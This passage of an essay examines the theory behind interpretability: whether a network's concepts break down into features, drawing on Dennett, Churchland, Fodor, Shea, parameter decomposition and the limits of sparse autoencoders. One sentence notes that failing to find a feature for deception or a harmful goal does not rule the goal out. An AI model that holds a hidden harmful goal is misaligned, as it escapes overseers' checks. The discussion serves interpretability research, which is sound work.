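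A researcher could test the feature on the texts in the lower rows and improve the label. Even with a better label, explaining how the feature works would require looking at its inputs.

A feature's outputs matter too. Smith gives an example from his study of how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. In a sentence like "The keys that the man holds are heavy", a model has to track that "keys" is plural to get the verb right. Some SAE latents seemed to do this, but the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested that many had a narrower role. Anyone who labelled them from those texts would have missed what they did in the relative clauses. Smith mentions this informally and gives no figures, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. He concludes that researchers should work out what a feature represents from its function,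 and not the other way round.

### Knowledge without a feature

Premise 4 seems natural to anyone who assumes that a system can use only the knowledge written down somewhere inside it. Dennett attacked this assumption in his 1982 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, from which Smith takes his alternative to the strong feature hypothesis.

Spitzer (2016) sets out Dennett's distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is one that the system physically stores and can interpret and use, like an entry in a table. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. If it stores the facts that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

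Tacit representation is knowledge built into how a system works, as in Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator explicitly represents the sum someone types in, the answer and some intermediate results. Its engineers arranged the circuits to behave in accordance with arithmetic. It doesn't look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4, and it has no stored rules that imply this.

Smith applies the idea to chess. A player choosing a legal move probably has some internal representation of the board, but we would then have to explain how the player picks a move on that internal board. Adding an explicit rule that knights move in an L shape doesn't complete the explanation either, because something still has to apply the rule to the position. At some stage the system must simply produce correct knight moves, and a collection of circuits and rules of thumb can do this without any feature for the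 rule.

His other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network for evaluating positions with a search through possible continuations. It might choose move A over move B because, over a very deep search, the positions that followed A were better on average. The program explicitly represents its final choice, and some information about the strength of positions can also be read off the network. But the reason A is better may not be stored in any single place, because it exists only at the level of the whole search.

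Smith uses AlphaZero to prove that a system can know something without having a feature for it. He would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. How much of a language model's knowledge has no corresponding feature is an open question.

Whether tacit knowledge counts as "representation" is disputed. Spitzer argues that it does, because a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of carrying it. She also says that the calculator adds correctly because of its circuits but doesn't use them as a representation. Williams and colleagues require that a system use its representations, so on their account the circuits might not qualify. The regress stops on either view, since nothing has to read the circuits for them to work.

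Tacit knowledge can be explained. An engineer can explain a calculator gate by gate. In the modular addition network, the cosine and sine of the sum are explicit, but the rule for adding angles is tacit. Researchers explained the rule by describing what the weights and neurons do, and they could not have found it by searching for a feature that stands for it.

### Which claims about features survive

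Several claims about features don't depend on premise 4. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions. Swapping Texas features for California ones still shows that those features affect the model's answer, however the model detects Texas. Claims that a circuit builds a feature from simpler ones don't depend on the premise either, provided that the inputs really are simpler.

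A weaker general theory also survives, in which directions are the main format a network uses to store its intermediate results, but each direction need not have a human meaning. A direction might work like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a definite job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and only someone who understands the program can say what it is for. Smith finds this theory more defensible and more interesting than the strong version, though he remains sceptical. He says it would count against the theory if a mechanism clearly did a job in the model but was hard to describe in terms of directions.

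A complete catalogue of features would not guarantee knowledge of everything a model can do. This matters most for safety. A researcher who wants an example of a model representing deception can look for a feature and may find it, but can't rule out a harmful goal just by failing to find a feature for it. Smith points out that bacteria pursue reproduction quite effectively with nothing inside them that represents that goal.

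### Concepts as points in a space

Suppose researchers had solved these problems and could trace every weight from the pixels to a "snout" feature and a "dog" feature. They would know how both features come to fire, but the regress of content would remain, because they would still have to explain what makes one feature stand for snouts and the other for dogs.

The philosopher Paul Churchland offered an answer called state-space semantics. On this theory, a concept is a point or region in a space with many dimensions, and its position gives it its content. In one of his examples, a space for faces, each dimension corresponds to a property that affects how similar faces look, such as nose width. Faces that people find similar lie close together. He drew the space with three dimensions but guessed that a realistic one would have at least twenty. An SAE describes activations in much the same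 form, with each latent as a dimension and its strength as the position along it. Objections to Churchland therefore also bear on the labels of latents.

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland's theory assumes what it has to explain. According to Churchland, two people have similar concepts when the concepts have similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same, so the theory explains shared meaning between concepts by assuming shared meaning between dimensions.

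Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also ask where the dimensions get their content. If "dog" gets its content partly from its position on a "snout" dimension, then "snout" can't get its content from "dog". "Snout" could get its content from its position in another space, but the dimensions of that space would need content too, which starts a regress. Alternatively, a dimension could stand for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why "dog" shouldn't then stand for dogs in the same way. If it did, its position in the space would do nothing to fix its content.

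They also point out that a theory of this kind explains relations between concepts only by taking its dimensions as given, so each dimension it adds is one more thing it doesn't explain. In the extreme case, every concept has its own dimension, and all we learn from the theory is that "dog" means dog. An SAE with a single latent for dogs has reached that extreme for dogs.

One reply is to allow only sensory properties as basic dimensions. Fodor and Lepore reject this as an implausible form of empiricism. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, argues that empiricism is more workable than it appears and might save Churchland's theory from these objections, although it raises further difficulties for the theory. An image network starts from something like sensory dimensions, the brightness values of its pixels, but photographs of dogs don't cluster neatly in pixel space. The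 network learns the dimensions that help to sort dogs, and the argument is about the content of those learned dimensions.

Another difficulty arises when two people's spaces have different dimensions. Someone who knows that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara, and someone who has never heard of Guadalajara lacks it. Fodor and Lepore say that Churchland's theory gives no way to decide how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

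### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Before 1998, Churchland held that a point gets its content from its position on the axes. In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he says the content comes from the point's position relative to other points that have content, together with its causal relations to stable features of the outside world. If that is right, we can compare two spaces without first finding out what their axes mean.

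He drew on an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who published a fuller version in 2000. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) proposes comparing two networks by giving both the same inputs and recording the activation that each input produces in the hidden layer, which lies between the input and the output. Researchers then measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

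For example, suppose that three colour samples produce these activations in a network with two hidden units and in another with three:

| Sample | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Purple | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) |
| Green | (0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |

In network A the distances are 0.3 from red to purple, 0.4 from red to green and 0.5 from purple to green. In network B they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each distance in B is twice the one in A, so the correlation is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units and no coordinates in common. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in one network would not change the correlation.

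Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of its light at different wavelengths. They fed the samples to the networks in four codings, which they compare to the sensory systems of different species:

- The real coding gave the network 12 measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary coding wrote each of the 12 measurements as eight binary digits, making 96 inputs.
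- The Gaussian coding spread each measurement over five units, with the units nearest to its value the most active.
- The sequential coding left out the measurements and gave only the sample's place in the dataset, from 001 to 627, one digit per unit.

The sequential coding is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the samples were in order of colour, with all the reds at the beginning. For each coding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, each from different random starting weights. They used the same correlation to compare the codings themselves, before any network had processed them:

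| Codings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same coding, different starting weights | identical | above 0.87 |
| Real and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary and either of these | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any other | almost none | somewhat lower |

In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the real coding (now with all 61 original measurements) and a version of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same coding but different numbers of units had an average correlation of 0.934, for both codings. The correlation between hidden layers and inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real coding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers weren't just copies of the input. But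 the correlation between networks trained on different codings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mainly to shorter training.

The evidence is strong that the number of units makes little difference, but weaker that networks with different senses come to represent colours alike. The real and Gaussian codings were nearly identical by the same measure before training, and the binary coding was fairly similar to both. Only the sequential coding differed much from the others, and it produced the lowest agreement. All the networks also learned from the same five colour labels, which pushed them towards the same groups.

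### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had confused neural space with semantic space. Each dimension of a neural space is a neuron, and a position is a pattern of activity. Each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness or nose width. Laakso and Cottrell had offered a way to compare the neural states of systems with different numbers of neurons. Their method compares the states that carry content, but the original challenge was about the content itself. To connect the two, Churchland needs an argument that similar arrangements of neural states have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore say that he gives none.

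They support this with an example about rocks. One person places the concept "rock" on just three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person places rocks at the same points on these dimensions but also has a fourth, for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet it would be odd to call their concepts of a rock similar. The same problem arises for neurons. If a pattern of activity in some neurons makes an animal flee, those neurons might have a different function, or none, as part of a larger brain.

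The rock example works well against the idea that it's enough for one space to fit inside another, but less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the distances in each space. Someone who thinks that rocks are animate will place them further from bricks and probably closer to animals, so the correlation will fall. It might not fall by much, because in a set of 627 items each item is in only about 0.3 per cent of the pairs. Two networks could agree on almost every distance and still differ over dogs and foxes, which is the distinction that a decomposition of "dog" has to explain.

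Fodor and Lepore object more generally to replacing sameness of content with similarity. They argue that being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but a theory of what "dead" means has to distinguish them. Shea replies that a theory based on similarity doesn't have to give up sameness. A correlation of exactly 1 would count as sameness, even if real networks never reach it.

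Shea also rejects the objection about dimensions, because it assumes that each hidden unit stands for a property, so that adding a unit adds a dimension of meaning. He proposes instead that the vehicles of content are clusters of activations. A network with three hidden units and one with ten can form the same clusters, and would then have the same vehicles. When networks form clusters and learn to give the same answers to the same samples, he takes a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as good evidence that they share content.

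A low score is harder to interpret. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón (2003) objects in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that two networks could have points with the same contents in different arrangements. Shea agrees, and so treats a high score as sufficient but not necessary for shared content. The networks trained on the real and sequential codings may share content despite a correlation of about 0.3, since both groups learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours.

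### What distances leave open

In 1992, Fodor and Lepore argued that nobody could tell whether two spaces contain similar relations without first knowing what the dimensions mean. Laakso and Cottrell answered part of this challenge by showing how to tell without that knowledge, using comparisons of distances.

But their method works only because they know which sample produced each activation. Without this information, the distances between points often don't determine what each point stands for. Take the 12-hour clock, with each hour as a point on a circle. Moving every label one hour forward changes what every point stands for but leaves the distances the same. Including reflections, one unlabelled clock face can be matched to another in 24 ways that preserve every distance. Causal relations to the outside world have to determine which match is right, as Churchland's 1998 account allows.

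Distances also reveal little about how a network produces its activations, so they don't help with the explanatory regress. Neuroscientists now use a similar method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain some of the method's contradictory findings on how closely such networks resemble primate vision. There are also many competing measures of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* treats it as an open question what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

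Once causal relations help to fix content, Fodor and Lepore can again ask why a concept's position matters at all. For Shea, distances determine only which activations belong to the same cluster, and so which vehicles of content the network has. A cluster's content then depends on the task-relevant properties its samples share. In a network trained on labelled examples, the task gets its content from the answers the trainers wanted.

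If Shea is right, the content of the parts depends partly on the content of the whole. A cluster in a dog-recognising network can stand for snouts because having a snout bears on whether something is a dog, and the trainers wanted the output to indicate dogs. A decomposition could still explain how the network detects dogs, because that depends on the internal states that carry content and the connections between them. It couldn't explain what makes the output stand for dogs, because the cluster stands for snouts only if the output stands for dogs. Shea worked the theory out for simple networks with known answers, and other theories of content needn't have this consequence.

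## The case for parts that represent nothing

Shea defends a careful version of the view that an explanation of a concept has to get down to parts that represent nothing. He was replying to one of Fodor's arguments against connectionism, the school of cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks. His reply is mainly about how a network acquires a representation. For explaining how a trained network works, the closest things to parts that represent nothing come from recent methods that break up the network's weights instead of its activations.

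### Fodor's dilemma

Connectionists hold that mental representations are distributed, meaning that each is a pattern across many units. Fodor asked what they are distributed over. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* reconstructs Fodor's argument as a dilemma in which there are only two possible answers and neither helps the connectionists.

Fodor thinks that if the units in a connectionist model stand for neurons, we learn nothing about psychology from connectionism, because everyone agrees that the brain must store concepts somehow and nobody thinks that each concept has its own neuron. Shea adds that many connectionists would reject this reading anyway, since the units in their models needn't match neurons one to one.

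If the parts of a concept are themselves representations, then "dog" is a pattern across units that stand for simpler properties. Fodor saw this as the old programme of building concepts out of more basic ones, which he thought had failed. Most words have no plausible definition. Typical examples can't take the place of definitions, because they don't combine the way meanings do. A goldfish, for instance, is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

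*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) discusses these simpler properties, which connectionists call microfeatures. The concept "bachelor" might be a list of values for features such as "adult", "human", "male" and "married", with "married" marked as absent. A network usually gets its microfeatures from the statistics of its training samples, so they may be finer than anything English has a word for. Otherwise, Fodor and Pylyshyn say, they are "perfectly ordinary semantic features", much like the ones lexicographers use to analyse meanings. That description also fits the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Many have no obvious name, but researchers still treat them as standing for properties.

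Fodor and Pylyshyn also warn that "distributed" can mean two things. A pattern of neurons may represent a cup although no single neuron represents anything. But if "cup" is a pattern of microfeatures such as "has a handle", the parts represent things as well, and we have explained one concept with several others. They add that "has a handle" is more like part of a definition of "cup" than a part of "cup" in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A system could use separate, unstructured symbols for "cup" and "has a handle".

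Chalmers (1993) replied in *Connectionism and compositionality* that the microfeature models Fodor and Pylyshyn attack differ greatly from real connectionist models. In many networks, a concept has no fixed pattern. For example, in a network that Jeffrey Elman built to read sentences, a word affects the hidden layer differently depending on its position, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce different patterns. If the pattern for "dog" also changes with context, no single list of microfeatures is the network's concept of a dog. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had acknowledged that the list might depend heavily on context, and the microfeatures are still representations even if the list changes. To escape the dilemma, a connectionist needs units that matter to psychology without representing anything.

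### Learning a concept one doesn't have

Another of Fodor's arguments starts from his view that all learning consists of testing hypotheses against experience. On this view, someone who learns that birds typically have feathers must have been able to represent that hypothesis before testing it. Suppose a child learns the concept "dog" by testing a guess about which animals people call dogs. If the guess is "the dogs", the child already has the concept. If the guess is "the furry animals that bark", the child has only combined concepts it already had.

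On this view, nobody can learn a concept unless it combines ones they already have. Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts aren't combinations, and concluded that they must be innate, even ones like "carburettor", as Shea points out.

The usual reply is that not all learning is hypothesis testing. Someone who meets an unfamiliar animal might notice its obvious features, form a new mental symbol for it, and assume that animals of its kind share some hidden nature. The features help connect the symbol to the animal, but they aren't the symbol's meaning. The symbol stands for the animal because the two are causally connected. Fodor eventually accepted that people acquire some concepts without testing hypotheses, though he still held that the process depends on innate constraints.

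Shea agrees with the usual reply but thinks it leaves unchallenged Fodor's deeper assumption that psychology can explain a new representation only as a reasonable step from the contents of earlier ones. The learner in this story still starts with representations of the animal's features. On Fodor's view, any other way of getting a concept would be like getting it from a bump on the head. Shea thinks the same assumption lies behind the dilemma about distributed representations. If only contents can explain where a new representation comes from, its underlying units must either have contents themselves or be irrelevant to psychology.

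### From correlation to representation

Shea proposes instead that representations can be distributed over units that merely carry correlational information. Before training, a network's weights are arbitrary. Each hidden unit's activity still correlates with many properties of the input, but there is no reason to say that it stands for one of them rather than another. Training exploits these correlations, and correlations between units, as it adjusts the weights. Gradually, inputs that need similar treatment come to produce similar patterns of activity in the hidden layer, and these patterns form clusters that the later part of the network uses to produce its answers. Shea argues that the clusters are by then representations, and this explanation of how they formed does not rely on individual units having content.

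His main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. They trained it to turn written English into a code for its pronunciation. The training didn't specify a division between vowels and consonants, and the hidden layer had none beforehand. After training, the hidden layer sorted inputs into vowels and consonants before the network chose a sound. A list of letters wouldn't have been enough for this, because "y" is a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "gym".

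Whether the vowel cluster represents vowels depends on what representation is, and Shea tries two theories of it. On Fodor's own theory, a state represents vowels if it varies with them and if its correlations with other things depend on its correlation with vowels. The vowel cluster also correlates with certain letter shapes, but only because tracking vowels helped the network choose sounds. On Shea's theory, which he calls infotel semantics, a state represents whatever it had to keep track of for training to produce the right behaviour. Both theories imply that the hidden layer represents vowels after training and not before.

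The input units of NETtalk do represent text, so some parts of the network have content from the start. But Shea says their content plays no part in the explanation. The units matter because their activity correlates with features of words, and training can use the correlation. The network doesn't define a vowel as some complicated property of strings of letters.

Shea takes his example of single input units that seem to have no content from the colour networks of Laakso and Cottrell. Their binary coding has 96 input units, each holding one digit, so a measurement of 211 is entered as 11010011 across eight units. Shea argues that a single digit makes sense only as part of the whole number. A small change in the measurement can indeed change every digit, as when 127 (01111111) becomes 128 (10000000). But the leftmost digit does show whether the measurement is at least 128, and one could say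 that it stands for 128 just as the 2 in "211" stands for two hundred. The example is therefore less clear than Shea suggests, though this only slightly weakens his argument, which requires only that training doesn't depend on what the digits mean.

Shea thinks something similar happens in people. According to John Morton and Mark Johnson's theory of face recognition, babies are born with a tendency to look at moving shapes arranged roughly like a face. Experiments found it in babies 30 minutes after birth. This tendency gives another system many faces to learn from, and that system picks up the statistical patterns that distinguish one person, say John, from everyone else. Light from John's face carried correlational information about him from the start, but the baby represents him only after learning to use that information. Shea counts this as learning because the process extracts the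 information from encounters with John, unlike a change caused by a bump on the head.

The explanation of NETtalk still uses the concept "vowel", because it correlates activity in the network with vowels in the input. It does not refer to anything in the network that already represents vowels.

### How a concept arises and how it works

If Shea is right, networks can acquire representations they did not start with. That answers Fodor's argument about learning, but it does less to explain how a network uses a concept once it has one. Shea separates the two tasks. He uses the activity of single units to explain how NETtalk's representations develop, and its clusters, which have content, to explain how the trained network operates. The hidden layer distinguishes vowels from consonants, and the output layer uses the distinction.

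Even if all this is true, the history of the network's training doesn't explain how its hidden layer tells a vowel from a consonant. Much the same history, in which training gradually corrects arbitrary weights in response to errors, would fit the colour networks or a network that recognises dogs, so it can't explain how any of them does its particular job. A network can also work without such a history, as the artificial curve detectors described earlier do with weights that researchers wrote by hand. In the face example too, the newborn's tendency plays no further part once the child can recognise John.

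One could also describe the trained network at the level where Dennett's regress stops, as a long list of additions and multiplications. But reading the list wouldn't show a person why the network treats "yes" and "gym" differently, and they would have to redo the whole calculation to find out what would happen if one weight changed.

People can follow the explanation of the modular addition network, even though one neuron's contribution means nothing on its own, because an integral describes what all the neurons do together. Without a similar formula for vowels or dogs, researchers need another way to group millions of weights into parts that a person can study.

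### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such groups. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company that now develops the method, take apart a model's weights because activations don't immediately explain the computations that produced them. A piece of a weight matrix is a good candidate for a part that represents nothing, though the researchers were not trying to answer Fodor.

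Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write all the weights of a trained network as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

As with activations, countless sums would fit, so Braun and colleagues train the components to meet three conditions.

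- **Faithfulness.** The components should add up to the original weights. The penalty is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum.
- **Minimality.** A few components should be enough for any one input x. The method estimates which k components matter most for x and adds them together to make a reduced set of weights, κ(x). The penalty is D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x))), the difference between the outputs of the original network and the reduced one.
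- **Simplicity.** Each component should contain as little machinery as possible. The penalty is Σ|λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, summed over the components in use. The λs are singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The penalty therefore favours components that act along few directions in few layers.

These conditions refer only to weights and outputs, so a researcher could apply them to a dog-recognising network without knowing that it recognises dogs.

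Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. One, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. If only the third feature is present, the network multiplies the other columns by zero, so it doesn't need them. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could find at most two parts because the matrix has only two rows.

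The new method found all five. The average cosine between the components and the true columns was 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. However, the components were too short, averaging 0.893 times the correct length.

The method was also expensive, since every component was as large as the whole network, and it gave good results only if the researchers chose k well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with much smaller pieces. They split each weight matrix W separately:

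W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

When an activation a reaches the matrix, each piece contributes u_c(v_c · a), which is the direction u_c scaled by how far a lies along the direction v_c. On the network with five features, this version got the directions right to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1 per cent.

The new version replaces the fixed k with a small network that predicts how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. The method tests a prediction g by multiplying the piece by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0, removing the piece partly or completely, alone or with other unimportant pieces, should leave the output unchanged. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both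 as important.

The stricter test changed one of the earlier results. Braun and colleagues had trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and their method divided its output weights into 100 parts, roughly one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the output weights worked as a single block, which the network used for every function. They blamed the earlier result on a bad choice of k. They also say they were originally unsure which answer was right, so researchers don't always have an agreed list of parts even for a toy network.

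### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model. Their version also searches for the removals that do the most damage, because random ones might miss them. Its objective has five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The adversarial and random terms measure how much the output changes when the method removes supposedly unimportant pieces. The importance term keeps down the number of pieces that matter for each input, and the frequency term discourages pieces that matter for many inputs. The last term keeps the remainder small, meaning the part of the original weights that the pieces don't capture. The βs set how much each term counts.

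The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and is the largest that these papers decompose as a whole. The decomposition leaves out only the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The researchers divided the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 mattered at each position in a text. When the researchers repeated the process with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in regular use hardly changed. By contrast, the number of latents in transcoders, the SAE-like networks behind attribution graphs, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model and not just how many were available.

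The 205 pieces are far from a complete account, however. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When they searched hard for harmful removals, the divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, but pieces rated unimportant can evidently change the output a lot when combined in the wrong way.

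In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter was less sure that a full explanation would be short enough to understand, because transformers didn't seem very sparse, but thought small transformers might have such an explanation. The method hasn't settled this even for the small model, because the model loses so much performance without the other pieces.

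### Whether the pieces need labels

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that swapping all the labels in a diagram of a network would not change what the network does. The same is true of labels on pieces of a model's weights, but a person who wants to understand the pieces usually has to label them.

Bushnaq and colleagues label a piece by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the model's second attention layer, they found pieces for the word "it", for conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and for "to be" and similar verbs. They also tested how easy the pieces were to interpret by giving a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. After they filtered out very low importances, the pieces did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable parts, but it fits poorly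 with the view that the parts should represent nothing, because a piece does well on the test only if the texts that activate it have something recognisable in common.

Taking apart the weights can bring back the labelled features when it was supposed to find something more basic, and the formula for a piece explains how. The weights in u_cv_cᵀ are the same for every input, so they resemble the circuits of Dennett's calculator, which do arithmetic without representing any particular sum. But v_c · a changes with the input, and if it is high whenever the text contains a form of "to be", it behaves very much like a feature. In the toy network with five features, each piece corresponds to exactly one of them.

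Whether such a label is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The pieces for "it" and for "to be" work together to detect phrases like "it is". Neither piece detects the whole phrase, so their labels don't presuppose the ability they explain. But labelling a piece "forms of 'to be'" doesn't explain how the model recognises those forms. Explaining that would require tracing the direction the piece reads back through the earlier weights. Likewise, a piece that reads a "dog" direction needs the label "dog", but the model has already recognised the dog by the time the piece receives its input.

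Some pieces need no such label. Two of those in the same attention layer are active at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions, so they can hardly stand for a particular category of text. Together they raise the model's attention to words a short distance back, and have a weak or negative effect on attention to words further away. Attention to recent words fell sharply when the researchers removed one of the pair, but not when they removed other pieces of the same matrix. A person can follow this explanation without knowing what any of the words mean. It is a good example of the kind of explanation the third group wants, but looking at the previous few words is a much simpler task than recognising a verb, let alone a dog.

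## Whether there are smallest parts

Unlike Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of weights, dictionaries of latents tend to use all the capacity researchers give them, often for narrower versions of latents that a smaller dictionary already had. So it isn't clear that features have smallest parts, or that only one list of them is correct.

Whether there are smallest parts matters because a decomposition that ends in basic parts, each simpler than the concept it helps to explain, ends the regress of explaining features by other features. If researchers can always replace the parts with others that work equally well, critics can reply that the parts belong to the description and not to the network. The decomposition may then only have relabeled the concept. The question matters less to people who want an explanation in terms of parts that represent nothing, because even the smallest features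 would still represent something.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its units breaks down further). A set can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a dictionary might contain only atomic units and still miss half of them.

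### Coloured shapes

Smith describes a network that represents coloured shapes with a separate direction for each of three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square). He warns that an SAE with too many latents could learn the nine combinations of colour and shape instead of the six real features. Smith gives no numbers, so the arithmetic below is not his.

Suppose that the six directions are at right angles and each has length 1. The activation for a red triangle is then red + triangle. Two different dictionaries can reproduce it:

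| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a red triangle | "red" and "triangle" | "red triangle" |
| Total strength | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The combined latent points halfway between the two directions. Scaled to length 1, it is (red + triangle)/√2, so a strength of √2 gives back the original activation. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the nine combinations. In the earlier example of "snout" and "fur", the merged latent had a lower penalty because the two always occurred together. Here every colour occurs with every shape, and the combined latents still have a lower penalty as long as the dictionary has room for all nine.

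Suppose a researcher wants to know how the network represents red triangles. The six-latent dictionary shows that the network combines a colour with a shape. The nine-latent dictionary shows only that the "red triangle" latent is active, which repeats the concept the researcher wanted explained. The larger dictionary gives a worse explanation, even though its reconstructions are perfect and its labels are easy to read.

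The two dictionaries also differ on anything new. Suppose that the researcher removes all the red triangles from the SAE's training data. The six separate latents can still reconstruct one, because "red" and "triangle" both occur in other shapes. The SAE with combined latents now has only eight, since it never needed one for red triangles. These could produce the right activation if one of them had a negative strength:

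red + triangle = (red + circle) + (blue + triangle) − (blue + circle)

But an SAE's strengths can't go below zero, so nothing can cancel the unwanted blue and circle. The closest the eight latents can get is an equal mixture of "red circle", "red square", "blue triangle" and "green triangle". This mixture has two-thirds of the right amount of red and of triangle, plus a third of each wrong colour and each wrong shape. The squared error is a third of the activation's squared length.

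Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran a similar test on synthetic data. They trained SAEs on some pairs of features and found that the SAEs failed on a held-back pair. To find out why, they kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced the calculation of the strengths with a slower search for the best strengths on each input. This didn't solve the problem, but the same search recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. So the fault lay in the directions the SAEs had learned. Combined latents would cause this, but directions can also be wrong in other ways.

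### Splitting and absorption

SAEs trained on real language models also replace general latents with more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, separate latents for breeds replace the cat latent. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) that split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for commas as punctuation and another for question marks, but none for punctuation marks in general.

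In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues. An SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general latent doesn't activate on "lion".

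This happens for the same reason as in the coloured shapes example. Suppose that the activation for "lion" is the sum of a "starts with L" direction and a "lion" direction, each of length 1. Using both latents gives a sparsity penalty of 2. If the "lion" latent tilts to include "starts with L", it can represent the activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41. The "lion" latent then contains the first-letter information, so a researcher who looked only at the "starts with L" latent would wrongly conclude that the network had missed it.

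A strong enough sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, so that specific latents disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays, using a penalty that charges λ for each active latent. Suppose that an input involves k kinds of fruit, and that each has some detail of size α beyond what all fruit share. Separate latents cost λk. One "fruit" latent costs only λ, but it adds an error of α²k because it loses the details. The single latent is therefore cheaper when λ is above

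λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With three kinds of fruit and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 cases that Zhang and colleagues tested. A number that the researcher chose can therefore affect whether an SAE returns one feature for "fruit" or separate features for "apple", "banana" and "pear".

### Stitching SAEs together

Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether the extra latents in a larger SAE contain new information or only divide up what a smaller SAE already captures. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

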